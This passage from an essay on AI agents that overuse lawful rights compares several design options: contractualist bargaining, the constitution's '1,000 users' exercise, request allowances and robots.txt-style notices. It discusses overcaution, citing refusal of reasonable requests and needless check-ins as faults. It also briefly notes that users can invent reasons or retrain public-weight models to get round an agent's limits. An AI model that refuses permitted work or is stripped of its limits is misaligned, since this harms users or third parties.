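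Purpose alone rarely limits how often an agent may use a right. It is a better guide if the agent also considers that other people hold the same right for the same reason. A person whose daily requests keep a records office from answering anyone else defeats the purpose of freedom of information law. But an agent can't tell that it is doing this unless it knows how long the office's queue is.

A developer has fairly good authority for this design, since the purposes come from public law rather than the company's opinions. Ordinary users would hardly notice it, because ordinary uses nearly always fit those purposes. But a user who wants to evade it can invent a better reason for the request.

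### What the affected parties would agree to

Another design has the agent work out what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from contractualism, the view that people with different values should settle what to do by fair agreement. Because real negotiation over every decision would take far too long, the paper proposes that an AI system approximate the agreement with quicker methods, and put in more effort only when a better answer is worth it.

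One way to measure the value of an agreement is to multiply together each party's gain over what it would have without the agreement. Suppose an agent has found 40 flaws in a program whose volunteer maintainers are free to ignore reports. The gains below are invented.

| What the agent does | Gain to the reporting company | Gain to the maintainers | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends all 40 reports unchecked | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 |
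| Sends the 10 most serious, each with a tested fix | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 |
| Sends nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sending all 40 reports gives the largest total gain, but nearly all of it goes to one side. Multiplying the two sides' gains, instead of adding them, favours the arrangement in which both gain a good deal.

The agent can estimate these gains in several ways. It can ask the maintainers, which Levine and colleagues call actual bargaining. It can simulate the negotiation from what it knows about each side, or imagine what would happen if everybody acted the same way, which they call universalization. It can also apply a ready-made rule, such as "never send more than ten reports at once". The agent should choose the method with the highest value of

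E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C]

where each Δu is one party's gain, C is the cost of using the method, and E means the average over what the agent doesn't know. Suppose the ready-made rule would produce an average product of 25 at no cost, simulation 30 at a cost of 2, and asking the maintainers 31 at a cost of 10. The agent should simulate, because 28 is the highest result.

However, the formula's result depends on the units used to measure gains and costs, and it shouldn't. If the units are a tenth of the size, each gain and cost becomes ten times as large, but the product of two gains becomes a hundred times as large. Simulation then scores 2,980 and asking the maintainers scores 3,000, so the agent should ask them after all. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way of making their idea precise, and a version that put benefits and costs on the same scale would avoid this problem.

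A more serious difficulty is that a hypothetical bargain depends on what each party could get without an agreement. Maintainers can ignore reports, so a company has to offer them something. But a council must answer records requests, so a requester who refuses to negotiate keeps the full right to make them. The bargain will then favour the requester, because the council has little to offer in return. The method therefore gives the least protection to receiving institutions with the fewest legal ways to protect themselves.

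The agent could instead imagine what people would have agreed to before knowing whether they would be requesting records or waiting for them. They would probably accept some limit on heavy use. But the agent or its developer would have to decide which version of this imagined negotiation to follow.

Simulated consent also gives a developer weaker authority than real consent does. Levine and colleagues like contractualism partly because it prevents one party from imposing its views on the rest, but a company that simulates everyone else's side of the negotiation could still impose its own. Where practical, asking the institution is better because nobody has to guess what it wants. Curl's maintainers made a small bargain of this kind when they asked Anthropic to send its findings in one email.

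Universalization is more promising for everyday use because asking "What if everyone did this?" takes little effort. Levine and colleagues cite research in which it helped AI systems cooperate over shared resources. Records queues and tennis courts are shared resources, like a lake full of fish, so the question suits them too.

### Judging a response as a policy

In a related exercise from Claude's constitution, Claude imagines 1,000 different users sending the same message. Askell and colleagues give the example of a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can usually answer. Claude should be more hesitant to give detailed instructions for making such gases at home. Askell and colleagues add that Claude should refuse some tasks even if only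 one user in a million could use them to cause harm, and may do others even if most users have bad intentions.

This version of the exercise is about what different users intend. When the harm comes from the combined effect of many requests, perhaps none of the 1,000 users intends harm, so the model also has to add up the effects of helping them all.

Suppose 1,000 patients ask their agents to book an appointment at a clinic with 1,500 free slots. If each agent books one slot, every patient gets an appointment and 500 slots remain. If each agent also books a spare in case the patient can't make the first, the slots run out after 750 patients, and 250 get nothing. Booking spares is therefore a bad policy, even though it looks harmless in any one conversation. Each agent can instead book one slot and rebook if the patient's plans change, which fixes the problem without turning anyone away.

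The figure of 1,000 is hypothetical, and the harm depends on the real total. If 20 people use the model to book at this clinic, the spare slots do no harm. A model can't learn the total from a single conversation, but its developer can often find it out. The constitution lets Anthropic issue more specific guidelines based on patterns that individual conversations don't reveal. A developer that saw thousands of spare bookings could tell its model to stop making them.

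The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does without being asked. This distinction suits parallel use. A chatbot that suggests a formal records request to someone who only wanted a figure has prompted a request that might not otherwise have been made, so it needs a better reason than one that drafts a letter the user had already decided to send.

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to take care over helping with acts that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society", and to consider how many people a harm affects. These considerations go beyond the entitlement boundary and rest on the company's authority alone. That authority is enough to justify changing how an agent books appointments, but it is a much weaker basis for denying a patient an appointment. The constitution also warns that unhelpful answers have downsides, and it lists refusing reasonable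 requests because of unlikely harms as a fault to avoid.

### Limiting numbers and asking the principal

The simplest design limits how often an agent can act without asking its principal. For example, under a general instruction, it might send any one office up to ten formal requests a year, but have to ask before sending more. Almost no ordinary user would reach that limit.

An agent could ask its principal once about a whole batch of requests, and include the total time they would take to handle, instead of asking about each one. The constitution criticises needless check-ins on simple tasks, and people who get too many questions stop reading them. A principal who learns that 120 planned requests would take a town's clerk about 360 hours can send them all, choose the ten most useful or drop the idea, but can't later claim not to have known the total.

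Agency law supports this design. Human agents must act within the authority their principal gave them and must sometimes ask what the principal wants. Kolt and colleagues suggest testing whether AI assistants exceed their authority in unfamiliar situations and how often they ask for clarification. A court or legislature could use similar tests to decide whether a developer took reasonable care.

Asking gives the principal back the chance to show restraint, but they may not use it. A company that sells information from public records will approve all 120 requests at once. The developer could impose a fixed maximum, but this would also stop a newspaper that is investigating a corrupt police force, and it comes closer to the private veto that makes refusals objectionable. A better rule might let users exceed the allowance if they explain why. Some would lie, but part of the responsibility for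 the harm would then shift to them, as the constitution says about false explanations in general.

An allowance also needs a reliable count. An agent that begins each conversation with no record of earlier ones will restart the count each time. The developer would have to keep a tally for each user, which means recording whom that user has written to. It could store only the number of letters sent to each office and delete the letters themselves, but some users would reasonably object even to that.

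### Switching to another model

A principal who dislikes an agent's limits can use a different agent. O'Keefe and colleagues expect there may be a market for AI henchmen. The market for agents that merely use every lawful right to the full should be larger, since their buyers need not fear prosecution. A company can also download a model with public weights and train it to ignore any limits it came with.

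O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to keep unlawful agents out of use, such as requiring approval before anyone deploys an agent in a high-stakes role or denying unlawful agents access to large computing facilities. Those measures would be excessive for an agent that writes too many letters.

How much switching matters depends on who causes the harm. The woman who asked about her council's bins only wanted a figure, so if her chatbot finds the published answer, she will not look for another chatbot that proposes a formal request. But a company whose business depends on mass requests will switch right away.

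Suppose that 100 companies each send 1,000 requests a year, and 100,000 people each send one because a chatbot suggested it, although a published answer would have satisfied them. If developers with 80 per cent of the users in both groups make their models search for published answers and limit bulk requests, 80,000 of the individual requests are no longer sent. The companies switch to other models and still send all 100,000 requests. A legal cap of 20 requests per company would cut the companies' total to 2,000, if they obeyed it, but would not reduce the individual requests. Together, the two measures would cut the overall total from 200,000 requests to 22,000.

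Limits built into agents therefore work best against parallel use, which the law can hardly curb without restricting people who have done nothing unreasonable, while legal limits work best against deliberate repetition. Developers have a better chance of limiting escalation, because neither side wants to pay for an endless exchange of letters. If an agent stops after a few rounds and asks its principal what to do, the principal has little reason to replace it.

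Institutions could also state their own limits directly to agents. Since the 1990s, websites have used a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Compliance is voluntary, and some AI companies' programs have ignored it. A records office could use a similar notice to ask agents to search its past answers first and send one request at a time. Developers could train their agents to follow the notice, and a legislature could forbid people to evade it, as Congress did with limits on ticket purchases.

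This would give the limit public authority and also bind people who switch models. But an office that dislikes scrutiny would have an incentive to claim that it can handle only one request a year. The legislature would need to set a minimum number of requests that every office must accept, and an independent reviewer would have to check whether offices that asked to accept fewer really lacked the staff.
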